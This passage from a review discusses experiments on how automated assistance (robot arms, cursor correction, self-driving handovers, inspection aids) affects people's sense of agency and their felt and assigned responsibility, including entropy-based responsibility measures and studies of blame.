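Two recent lines of research use more than three or four levels. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) studied interfaces made up of many small robotic modules that help the user with a task. Its nine levels of assistance varied how autonomously the system acted and whether the modules coordinated through a proxy. Across three experiments, it examined the level of assistance, the difficulty of the task and the predictability of the modules.

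Jobert and colleagues found that more assistance meant a weaker sense of agency, however difficult the task was. Predictability mattered only for the techniques that gave the least assistance. Perhaps people need to do a good part of the work themselves before they have expectations that a robot can violate.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to steer a robot arm towards a small can with a joystick. A computer combined their commands with its own, which pointed straight at the can. The computer's share of control was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants rated four statements about their control on a five-point scale, and all four ratings fell as the computer's share rose.

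The fall was uneven. The table gives p-values for each pair of neighbouring levels. A value below 0.05 is usually treated as a reliable difference.

| Statement | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm obeyed my will | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.166 |
| I was controlling the movement | 0.135 | 0.0006 | 0.00005 | 0.135 |
| The arm moved as I intended (reversed item) | 0.377 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.442 |
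| I was causing the movement | 0.224 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.428 |

On every statement, the reliable differences are in the middle of the range of robot authority. Giving the robot the first or last quarter of the authority had no detectable negative effect.

Automating the first quarter of the steps may still reduce the feeling of control. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a small loss. The five-point scale also leaves little room to record a change at either end, for people who already feel almost completely in control or hardly in control at all. The statistical test treated each participant's five ratings as if they came from five different people, which makes small differences harder to detect.

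Collier and colleagues suggest that people feel less in control when the arm moves in a different direction from the one they commanded. The angle between the two directions grows almost evenly with α, so it doesn't by itself explain why the ratings fell unevenly. For example, if the user pushes the joystick straight ahead and the robot's equally strong command points 40 degrees to the left, the arm goes about 10 degrees off the user's course at α = 0.25, 20 degrees at 0.5, 30 degrees at 0.75 and 40 degrees at 1. People may tolerate a small deviation as their own imprecision and, beyond some point, stop regarding the movement as theirs. In a separate comparison, most participants failed to notice a difference of 0.1 in α, but a difference of 0.2 was usually noticeable.

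The label "full autonomy" can also mislead. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while users pushed the joystick, and how they pushed it set the speed, but they had no say in where the arm went. Their position was similar to that of someone who engages a heading chosen by software, and they too had a low sense of agency.

When participants could set α themselves with a dial, few tried to keep as much control as possible. They did 192 trials, grasping either a bottle, which was easy, or a golf ball on a tee, which was harder. The average setting was around 0.5 in 54 per cent of trials, around 1 (full assistance) in 20 per cent and 0 (no assistance) in only 5 per cent. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials people didn't move it after they began, so the preference for the middle may be mostly inertia. But inertia doesn't explain why full assistance was so much more common than none.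 More assistance also made movements shorter and more direct, and some participants evidently thought that was worth the loss of control.

### When control changes hands

Except in the trials with the dial, the level of automation in these experiments stayed the same while a person acted. In a car it can change mid-journey, and the driver doesn't always choose when. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when alerted. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses a driving simulator with 33 participants to study how these transitions affect the sense of agency. It also covers how dangerous the transitions seemed, how much people trusted the car and whether they agreed with its decisions to hand over. It makes sense to ask about agreement separately, because a driver may think the car was right to hand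 back control and still feel that they had no control over the decision.

Interviews with drivers of semi-autonomous cars in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) suggest why a handover might not restore the feeling of control. Some drivers found handovers predictable, but others found them frightening. The car may return control in a bend, when a driver who has been relying on it is least likely to be following the road. One driver described taking over by accident. The system needs a little pressure on the steering wheel to detect that someone is there, but if you flinch and grab the wheel, "it's yours". That driver suddenly has to do all the steps without having decided to, and so probably doesn't feel in charge at that moment.

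### Is the decline a slope or a series of drops?

When software takes over a whole step, the change is a sudden drop, because a step such as a button press can't be partly handed over. The evidence suggests that these drops vary too much for the number of automated steps to predict how people will feel. In Didion and colleagues' game, people pressed one key in both conditions and the computer did the rest. The only difference was whether the key specified anything. When it did, people mostly judged "it was me", and when it didn't, they mostly judged "it wasn't".

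It might therefore be better to start by counting the decisions a system takes over. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) bases its four levels of automation on a model that divides an intentional action into what to do, whether to do it and when. The pilot who can only engage a proposed heading still decides whether to act but no longer decides what to do, and Zanatto and colleagues' prompted participants had less say over when to act. Binding was weaker in both cases, even though people still did the final step by hand.

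The steady declines in group averages can hide sudden drops in individual ratings. Suppose 12 people each rate their control at 3 until the software takes over one particular step, then at 0. Four of them lose the feeling when it takes over the decision, four when it takes over the wheel, and four when it takes over the button. The group averages are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, although nobody's feeling declined gradually. With only one rating per setting, it is also hard to tell a real drop from a careless answer. *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency*, an earlier study by the swarm researchers (Jobert, Leone and colleagues, 2025), hints that the feeling may change in steps. It also used nine levels of assistance, but only three types of sense of agency emerged, depending on how the modules coordinated.

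Even when assistance varies continuously, the feeling of control can change sharply over a small part of the range. *SoftNash* (2025) tested guidance that steers a person's hand more or less firmly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sense of agency rose from 3.7 to 5.4 between two neighbouring settings, then increased only slightly to 6.4 with no guidance at all. But engineers choose how to space the settings, and different spacing would make the same data look smoother or more abrupt. In a cockpit, how abrupt the change looks likewise depends on how the steps are counted.

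Losing whole steps to a system tends to weaken a person's sense of agency, and this can begin with the first step they give up. The evidence is stronger for people's own reports of control than for intentional binding. None of these experiments found a number of steps that a system can safely take over, and there is little reason to expect one, because the effect depends so much on which steps are automated and what else the person is doing. To predict the effect of a new feature, a designer would do better to identify the decisions the user will no longer make than to calculate the percentage of the task that will be automated.

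More automation doesn't always reduce the feeling of control, however. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people followed a moving target with a joystick. They felt more in control as automation increased, until the system's share passed 90 per cent.

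## Can a system do most of the work while the user still feels in control?

In Ueda and colleagues' joystick task, unlike in the cockpit, the person steers throughout and the computer only adjusts where the cursor appears. With this kind of help, people can feel as much in control as they did without it, and sometimes more, even when the system removes most of their error.

In each of two experiments, thirty people tried to keep a thin black cursor on the centre of a wide white bar as it slid left and right. The task was easy to understand but hard to do well, because the bar moved unpredictably, kept changing width and had no mark at its centre. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, which hid any odd movement as the help set in. People then steered for 11.6 seconds with the cursor visible. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how much control they had had over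 the cursor and how well they had performed.

The level of automation was the share of the tracking error that the computer removed:

error shown = (1 − automation level) × real error.

If someone's own steering would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, then at the 90 per cent level it appeared (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10 pixels away. Some trials had negative levels, which made the error look bigger than it was.

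| Automation level | A 100-pixel miss appears as | Rated control compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower |
| −33% | 133 pixels | No significant difference |
| 0% (manual) | 100 pixels | – |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference |
| 80% | 20 pixels | No significant difference |
| 85% | 15 pixels | No significant difference |
| 90% | 10 pixels | No significant difference |
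| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower |

The ratings don't fully support Ueda and colleagues' summary that the sense of agency grows with automation up to 90 per cent. Ratings were reliably higher than under manual control only at 33 per cent automation. From 66 to 90 per cent, there was no significant difference from manual control, but with 30 people a small gain or loss could easily go undetected. Ratings clearly fell between 90 and 95 per cent. It is unclear where they peaked, because the researchers tested no level between 33 and 66 per cent and different people took part in the two experiments.

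People's ratings of their own performance kept rising after their ratings of control had stopped rising. In the second experiment, they rated their performance highest at 100 per cent automation, where the joystick did nothing and they felt less in control than in manual mode. So they could think a trial had gone very well without feeling that they had controlled it.

The negative levels are worth a closer look. Rearranging the formula gives

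cursor position = (1 − a) × joystick position + a × centre of the bar,

where a is the automation level. This is the same blend of two inputs as in shared steering. At 33 per cent, the joystick position counts for 0.67 of its usual amount. At −66 per cent it counts for 1.66, so a movement of the hand shifts the cursor further than it would in manual mode. People had more influence over the cursor at −66 per cent and felt less in control of it. At 33 per cent they had less influence and felt more in control. Over this range, their ratings followed how well the tracking seemed to go and ran against how much they were contributing to it.

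### Comparison and success

The comparator model, the standard explanation of the sense of agency, does not easily explain that result. According to the model, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the senses will report. It then compares the prediction with what they do report. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event; otherwise, it feels like something that happened to them. Researchers have used the model to explain delusions of control in schizophrenia, in which patients feel that an outside force is moving their body.

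If the feeling of control depended on this comparison alone, accurate help could only reduce it. Each correction moves the cursor away from where the hand sent it, by a distance equal to the automation level multiplied by the real error. For a 100-pixel miss, that distance is 33 pixels at the level where people felt most in control, and zero in manual mode.

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) propose that people also use goal-directed inference: they expect to reach a goal when they are in control, so when they reach it, they conclude that they were in control. The inference isn't valid, because a machine's help could also explain their success, but it is usually a decent guess because most objects don't provide hidden help.

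The clearest evidence that success by itself makes people feel more in control comes from an experiment in which they had no assistance. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), 22 people steered a moving dot to a square that kept switching between white and blue at random. Reaching it while it was white counted as a success, and while it was blue as a failure. People couldn't time their arrival precisely, so the outcome was mostly luck. Successful and failed trials took about the same time and number of key presses, but people rated their control higher after a success. The difference was larger when there were more obstacles on the way.

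In that experiment the word "Success" or "Fail" appeared only after the steering had finished, so it changed what people concluded about the steering but can't have changed how it felt at the time. Ueda and colleagues also collected ratings after each trial, and they accept that people may have worked out their answers in retrospect. A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a driver feels in control in the middle of a bend.

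### Ignoring the wrong key presses

Wen and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other using a computer that helped people by ignoring some of their commands. Seventeen students steered a dot that moved across the screen at constant speed, aiming to get it into a square in one corner as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the trials, the computer executed every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any press that would have turned it away.

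People rated their control higher with the computer's help than without it at delays of 400 and 700 ms, and about the same at 100 ms. Yet the computer ignored 31.5 per cent of their key presses at 100 ms, 43.5 per cent at 400 ms and 50.4 per cent at 700 ms. If people mainly compare what they commanded with what they see, these ignored commands ought to have reduced their feeling of control.

Wen and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily people can match each press to its effect. They can do this when the dot turns almost at once. After a 700 ms delay, they may have pressed several more times, so they can no longer tell which press caused which turn and judge their control by the result instead.

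The result at the shortest delay has a simpler explanation. The help made people faster at 400 and 700 ms but not reliably faster at 100 ms, so at 100 ms they had no extra success to take credit for. It is harder to explain why their ratings didn't fall there, even though nearly a third of their presses did nothing. Perhaps they didn't notice, since only one participant said afterwards that the dot often failed to respond when it was moving straight towards the square.

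The gain in the feeling of control was also modest, and it made up for only part of the loss caused by the delay. People with help at 400 ms did at least as well as people without help at 100 ms, yet they felt less in control. Where a designer can make a system respond faster, that would probably increase the feeling of control more than adding assistance would.

### Does it work if people know about the help?

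Neither Wen and colleagues nor Ueda and colleagues told people that the computer was helping, so people may have taken credit only because they didn't know about the help. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) tested this in *Sense of agency in continuous action*. According to Oishi and colleagues, a message before each trial told people whether the computer would assist, and they still rated their control higher when it did. Nakashima and Kumada (2022) report in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* that this increase, too, came with long delays between action and outcome.

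In Nakashima and Kumada's own experiment, people reported some control even when they had none. Twenty-four people pressed a key to brake a moving circle and stop it near a goal. They knew that the circle would often stop by itself, whatever they pressed, and it did in 86 per cent of trials. In those trials, they rated their part in stopping it at about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 when their key press had applied the brake. However, they didn't know which trials were which, so the middling ratings may partly reflect uncertainty.

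People can know that help is switched on without knowing what it is doing at a given moment. The message in Inoue and colleagues' experiment didn't specify which key presses the computer would ignore. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), Wen, Yamashita and Asama made people look for the ignored presses. The steering task was nearly the same, and the computer again ignored wrong turns, which made up about 32 per cent of all presses. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers warned people that the dot might respond late or not at all. But this time they also asked after every trial whether the dot had responded late, and told people to give a lower agency rating whenever they realised that some presses hadn't worked.

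The help no longer increased people's sense of agency. Among the 16 people analysed, rated agency was lower with help than without it at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 ms, and no different at 240, 400 and 480 ms. At 160 and 320 ms, people felt less agency even though the help made them faster. More than half of them noticed that their key presses sometimes failed when the dot was travelling straight towards the goal.

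Wen and colleagues think that looking for delays drew people's attention away from the goal and towards the link between key press and turn. That is plausible, but the rating question had also changed. In 2015 people rated how far the dot was under their control. In 2017 they rated how far their key presses had caused the dot to change direction, and they were supposed to give a lower rating if they noticed failed presses. A person could reasonably answer "very much" to the first question and "only partly" to the second about the same trial, just as a driver can feel in control of a car while power steering supplies some of the force.

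So people can know in general that the system is helping and still feel in control. They are much less likely to feel that way when they watch closely for each correction, at least if the system responds quickly enough for them to spot one.

### Why there is a turning point

Cue integration theory, which Moore and Fletcher proposed in 2012, combines the two explanations. People have several cues to whether they are in control, and each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. With only two cues, the match between prediction and movement and the success of the action, the idea can be written as

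felt control = w × match + (1 − w) × success,

where w is the reliability of the match divided by the combined reliability of both cues.

Ueda and colleagues use the theory to explain why control ratings fell at the top of the range. At 33 per cent automation, people couldn't see where their own steering would have put the cursor, so they had only a vague idea how far the computer had moved it. A small gap could come from their own imprecision. At 95 per cent the gap was too large for that, so the match became a reliable cue and carried more weight. Some invented scores from 1 to 7 show how this could work.

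| Automation level | Success | Match | Weight on match (w) | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 33% | 4.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

As automation increases, felt control rises, levels off and then drops below its value under manual control. If the weight had stayed at 0.2, felt control at 95 per cent automation would have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0, far above the manual value.

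Five percentage points may make such a difference because people's steering changes as the assistance increases. For the same 100-pixel miss, the computer shifts the cursor by 90 pixels at one level and 95 at the other, which nobody could tell apart. But once the computer hides nearly all of an error, people see little sign that they are drifting, and Ueda and colleagues' example recordings show the joystick straying further from the target as the assistance increased. If the real miss grew from 100 pixels at the lower level to 200 at the higher one, the computer's shift would grow from 90 to 190. Ueda and colleagues also found, in an analysis they added afterwards, that larger gaps between the shown and the real tracking went with lower ratings of control.

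The theory deserves some suspicion because it is so flexible. Nobody measured the weights, and ratings can rise and then fall even if the weights stay the same. With w fixed at 0.5, for example, the scores in the table give 4.5, 4.75, 4.0 and 3.5. Wen and colleagues' two experiments provide better evidence that the weights shift, since almost identical help raised ratings in one and lowered them in the other. But the question was worded differently in each, which weakens that evidence too.

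If the theory is right, the turning point should move when the reliability of the cues changes. Ueda and colleagues give the example of a tanker, which responds to the helm so slowly that its crew can't easily compare what they ordered with what the ship does. Suppose this lowers w from 0.6 to 0.3 at 95 per cent. Felt control is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5, still above manual, so the turning point lies beyond 95 per cent. A very responsive tool should have the opposite effect. If w is 0.6 throughout, assistance never raises felt control, which is 4.8 in manual mode, still 4.8 at 33 per cent, and 3.6 at 90 per cent.

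Unpredictable controls should work like slow ones, since a person who doesn't know what to expect can't notice when the result is different. If so, people will tolerate the most automation in the machines they understand least. Ueda and colleagues propose testing the idea by changing how predictable the outcome is and seeing whether the turning point moves.

### A turning point in assisted pointing

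Coyle and colleagues had found signs of a turning point nine years earlier, measuring intentional binding instead of collecting ratings. In their experiment, 24 people used a mouse to hit one of two small targets, to the left and right of a starting area. Each time the mouse moved, the software also pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. The strength of the pull was 0 for no assistance, 3 for mild, 6 for medium and 9 for high. At the high setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

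When people hit the target, they heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later and estimated the delay. They did 36 trials at each level. A lower error means a shorter estimate, which Coyle and colleagues interpret as more agency.

| Assistance | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.78 ms | 70.70 ms |
| Mild | −16.32 ms | 82.03 ms |
| Medium | 9.93 ms | 85.92 ms |
| High | 4.53 ms | 79.54 ms |

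The estimates hardly changed between no assistance and mild assistance, then lengthened by 26 ms at medium assistance. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline in agency. They suggest there may be a "sweet spot" where the computer helps a lot without much loss of agency. People's comments after each block indicated that they had noticed even the mild help, which fits Inoue and colleagues' finding that people can know they are being helped and still feel in control.

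The overall test for any difference among the four levels was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The change from mild to medium had stronger statistical support (p < 0.01), but at 26 ms it is small next to standard deviations of 70 to 86 ms. Those standard deviations somewhat overstate the noise in the comparison, because each person went through all four levels. Still, the result should be replicated with more people and more levels before anyone builds an interface around it.

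The high setting is also puzzling because binding was no weaker than at medium, and if anything slightly stronger, even though the pointer could finish its movement without the person. This may be because people always clicked for themselves, and the interval they timed was the one between hitting the target and hearing the beep. The results may therefore reflect how assistance affects the action that follows it more than how people feel while the pointer is moving.

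Coyle and colleagues also made sure the computer would almost never guess wrong. They put one target on each side of the screen, so the direction of the first movement showed which one the person wanted. On an ordinary desktop, with a dozen icons close together, the same pull would sometimes drag the pointer to the wrong one. The person would then have to fight the assistance, and would lose the success that might have made up for being assisted.

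### Assistance that lowers the feeling of control

People can feel less in control even when their results improve. In Collier and colleagues' experiment with the robot arm, giving the robot a larger share improved performance but made people feel less in control. The same thing happened in *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks*, where people practised a task with a pendulum and reported less agency under every type of robotic assistance. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, people felt less agency with each reduction in their share of control over a cursor, and the differences were very large.

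The robot arm is the most useful comparison, because Collier and colleagues also blended the person's input with the system's. Two differences could explain the opposite result. First, the researchers told people before the trials that the robot would supply a fraction of the command, and showed them a diagram of how the blending worked. Inoue and colleagues' result suggests that this knowledge isn't enough by itself. Second, the can stood still, so when the arm veered left while the joystick pointed straight ahead, only the robot could have caused it.

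Ueda and colleagues used a moving target, which made the computer's contribution harder to notice. Suppose the bar's centre moves 200 pixels to the right and the person follows with a joystick movement worth 180. At 90 per cent automation, the cursor moves 198 pixels. It moves in the same direction as the hand, and the 18-pixel difference is easy to miss. The hand and cursor move together mainly because both are following the bar, but to the person this looks just like control.

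Users may also notice the help through physical contact. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), 20 people used a shoulder harness to operate a virtual gripper and feel what it was doing. When an object began to slip, the system helped to close the gripper, and people reported more agency the closer the timing of this help was to their own reaction time. Davis and colleagues also note that better performance may not increase the feeling of control in people who already feel strongly in control without help. That would fit the results with delayed dots and unmarked centres, where people had poor control without help.

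### What the 90 per cent refers to

In Ueda and colleagues' experiment, 90 per cent automation meant that the system corrected 90 per cent of the error. People still did all of the steering at every level, and they had a reason to keep at it because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. At 90 per cent they had as much to do as in manual mode. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a designer can automate nine steps in ten and leave the user feeling in charge.

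How much the system corrects depends on how accurate the person is. Suppose the bar's centre is 400 pixels to the right of the middle of the screen, and the joystick alone would put the cursor at 360. With the system set to 90 per cent, the cursor appears at 396. The system has closed nine-tenths of the gap but contributed only 36 of the 396 pixels, about 9 per cent. Someone with a steadier hand would get less help from the same setting. But when software picks the heading in the cockpit, it makes the whole choice, however well the pilot would have chosen.

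The computer also helped people do what they were trying to do. The instructions set the goal, so nobody had to decide which target to follow or whether to follow it, and there was only one right place for the cursor. A lane-keeping system is comparable as long as the driver wants to stay in the lane. It stops being comparable when it resists a driver who is steering around a pothole, because the more effectively it works, the further the car goes from where the driver meant it to go.

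Ueda and colleagues hope that leaving people a little of the control will help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Their experiment didn't test this, since the help never failed mid-trial, and there is reason to doubt it. If the system cut out while a person with 90 per cent assistance was missing by 10 pixels, the cursor would jump to 100 pixels from the centre. The person might have felt fully in control a moment earlier, with no idea how badly they were steering.

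The session took about 20 minutes, and each person saw the cursor for little more than a minute at any one level. They rated how much they controlled the cursor and how well they did. Nobody asked them whether they would accept blame if the cursor ended up in the wrong place, or whether they wanted to continue.

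## Do people feel responsible for results that a machine largely produced?

Someone can feel in control of a cursor but be unwilling to take the blame for where it lands. To judge whether people feel too responsible or not responsible enough, we need to know how much they contributed to the result, which is their causal responsibility.

Douer and Meyer work this out from how well an onlooker could predict the outcome by knowing only the machine's side. In their model, whatever the onlooker can't predict comes from the person:

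responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known.

Suppose aircraft turn left half the time and right half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the next turn. If the software's proposal predicts the turn correctly 90 per cent of the time, the uncertainty that remains is

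−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The pilot's share is therefore 47 per cent. If the proposal predicts the turn 99 per cent of the time, the share falls to 8 per cent. The first figure is high, even though the pilot overrules the software only one time in ten, because the onlooker can't predict when that will happen and rare surprises add a lot to entropy.

The measure counts only the influence that is the person's alone, whether or not it does any good. A pilot who decides every turn by tossing a coin scores 100 per cent, while one who carefully checks every proposal and always agrees scores zero, but could reasonably say the decisions were also theirs.

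Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that identifies targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They assume a rational operator who has some independent evidence and wants the same outcomes as the designers. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent, even though the operator always makes the final decision. The share is the same whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless the operator objects. This assumes the operator chooses equally well in both cases, but a real operator may find it easier not to intervene.

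### Judging one's own share

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer then tested how people behave and what they think they contribute. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item.

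The researchers controlled the accuracy of both the students and the systems. Every student used a weak system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a good one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The researchers set the students' own accuracy, without the light, at the same two levels by making the two kinds of rectangle overlap more for half of the students.

| Student's ability | System | Best share for the student | Actual share | Rating of own contribution (1–7) | Rating of another person's responsibility (1–7) |
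|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The "best share" is the share the formula gives for someone who combines both sources of information perfectly. Students' ratings of their own contribution followed the same order as their actual shares, so they had a fair idea of how much they were doing. The weaker students with the good system contributed least and gave themselves the lowest rating.

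Yet those students still contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the light too often, so their extra causal responsibility came largely from mistakes. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and following the light.

In a further analysis, people's ratings of their own responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. A user who overrates a system may therefore feel less responsible than their contribution warrants.

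These ratings measure only part of felt responsibility. The students rated how much they had used the light, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. They were not asked whether they would answer for a defective item that reached a customer. The closest question, which was about another person using the system, was whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process". Students rated it higher in all four cases, but the difference may come from the wording.

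*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which thirty students did the inspection task while thirty others sat behind them and watched. Inspectors and watchers answered the same questions. The inspectors all had low ability. Their actual share was 81 per cent with the weak system and 49 per cent with the good one, much as before.

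| Who gave the rating | Inspector's contribution with the weak system (1–7) | Inspector's contribution with the good system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers noticed less of a difference between the two systems than the inspectors did. When the good system contributed most to the result, observers therefore gave inspectors somewhat more credit than inspectors gave themselves, though they didn't rate the inspectors' contribution higher overall. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may do the same and blame users who were right to trust a system. The experiment supports the first part of that warning, but it didn't measure blame, and the observers had no authority over the inspector and nothing to lose.

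### Blaming the nearest person

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks, where managers had something to lose. When a sensor detects that a tank is empty, an alert appears and the operator presses a button to wash the tank. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. If the operator presses the button then, detergent ruins the milk, and after about five minutes the production line starts producing green cheese.

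The operator can check by leaving the control room, climbing a ladder and looking into the tank, which takes 15 minutes and costs the factory about 750 shekels if the tank is empty. Washing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Alerts are so reliable that, even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the tank is empty 99.775 per cent of the time. The expected costs are then

climbing the ladder: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels

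pressing the button: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels.

A rational operator should always press the button. The alert then fully determines the action, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

Douer and colleagues described an incident to five people at the factory. An operator, alone on a busy morning, obeyed a false alert and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control room operator thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings. In another scenario, an operator doubted an alert, climbed the ladder and found that the tank was empty after all. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker, who had blamed the first operator for obeying an alert, also held this one responsible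 for the delay caused by checking.

The supervisor did have an argument in the first scenario, because they had filled that tank only half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation leaves out this option. But calling looks obviously worthwhile only to someone who already knows that the alert was false. The 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, of which roughly one in 3,900 is false, so calling after every alert would save an average of 1.30 shekels' worth of milk and detergent per call.

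Five people are too few to show how managers in general assign blame, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They also cite the first inspection experiment as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, although the paper on that experiment concluded that people judged their own and others' responsibility much alike.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people in the operator's position after studying well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers that presented Elish's work. This can be accidental or intentional, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest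 in an investigation that ends with "human error".

The public seems to accept this way of assigning blame, at least for cars. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to read about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. Each participant read one of five versions. The driver was alert in one, and in the other four was distracted, either briefly or for longer, by the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

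People understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but blamed them about 10 points more, on a 100-point scale, than alert drivers. Their view of the driver's ability to prevent the crash had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver, the car or the manufacturer. They blamed a driver who had been thinking about dinner about as much as one who had been looking for a podcast. In every version, they blamed the driver far more than the car or the manufacturer.

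Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because long periods of supervision make people's minds wander. However, they deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have meant that staying alert was the driver's duty, which can be true even if few people could manage it. Earlier studies they cite found that people shift blame to the car or its maker when the driver has no way to override it. Having a steering wheel may therefore be enough to make a driver look responsible, whether or not they had time to use it.

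The entropy measure is an average over many events, so an investigator can't use it to judge a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) takes up this problem, starting with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether the resignation was fair depends partly on how many other warnings had been false alarms.

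They propose two measures for cases where the person chose the action. One compares the conclusion the person should have reached from all the evidence with the conclusions that the machine's evidence and the person's own evidence would each have supported alone:

share = distance from machine's conclusion / (distance from machine's conclusion + distance from own conclusion).

If the combined conclusion is 0.1 from the machine's and 0.3 from the person's, the person's share is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25 per cent. The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. It equals 1 for the best available action and falls exponentially as the chosen action gets worse.

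It is sound to judge a decision by what the person knew rather than by how it turned out. The score is more doubtful because it depends on the units. For the operator who suspects a false alert, climbing the ladder is 737 shekels worse than pressing the button. The climb scores e⁻⁷³⁷, which is practically zero, if the difference is measured in shekels, but e⁻⁰·⁷³⁷, or 0.48, if it is measured in thousands of shekels. Anyone who wanted to use such a score in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the choice of units.

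### Less responsible than whom?

The evidence so far suggests that people who use a system much better than they are feel they contribute little, while others may still blame them. Research on shared tasks also mostly suggests that people feel less responsible. *Check the box!*, a study of automated help in hiring, describes the *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave the responsibility to their co-workers. This also happens when the co-worker is an automatic system.

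People can feel less agency without feeling less responsible. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window didn't control the ball, but may feel entirely responsible for the window. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* is therefore wrong to infer that people who give orders must feel less responsible because they feel less agency.

*Responsible Automation* (2024) examines responsibility more directly, in the home. It cites earlier work in which people felt less responsible for the results of more autonomous technology, such as self-driving cars and robot lawnmowers. In the first of its two studies, 122 people considered what they would gain or lose by automating five everyday tasks, including gardening and paperwork. The seven possible losses included responsibility, meaning, competence and the chance to reflect.

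In the second study, 57 people in a lab used either an ordinary vacuum cleaner or a robotic one. They attributed more agency to the robot and felt more competent with the ordinary machine. These two perceptions largely explained how the device affected how responsible people felt for the result. It makes sense that someone who sees the robot as doing the cleaning, and doesn't feel skilful, takes less responsibility for the floor. But a badly cleaned floor does little harm, and people may think differently about responsibility when something serious has gone wrong.

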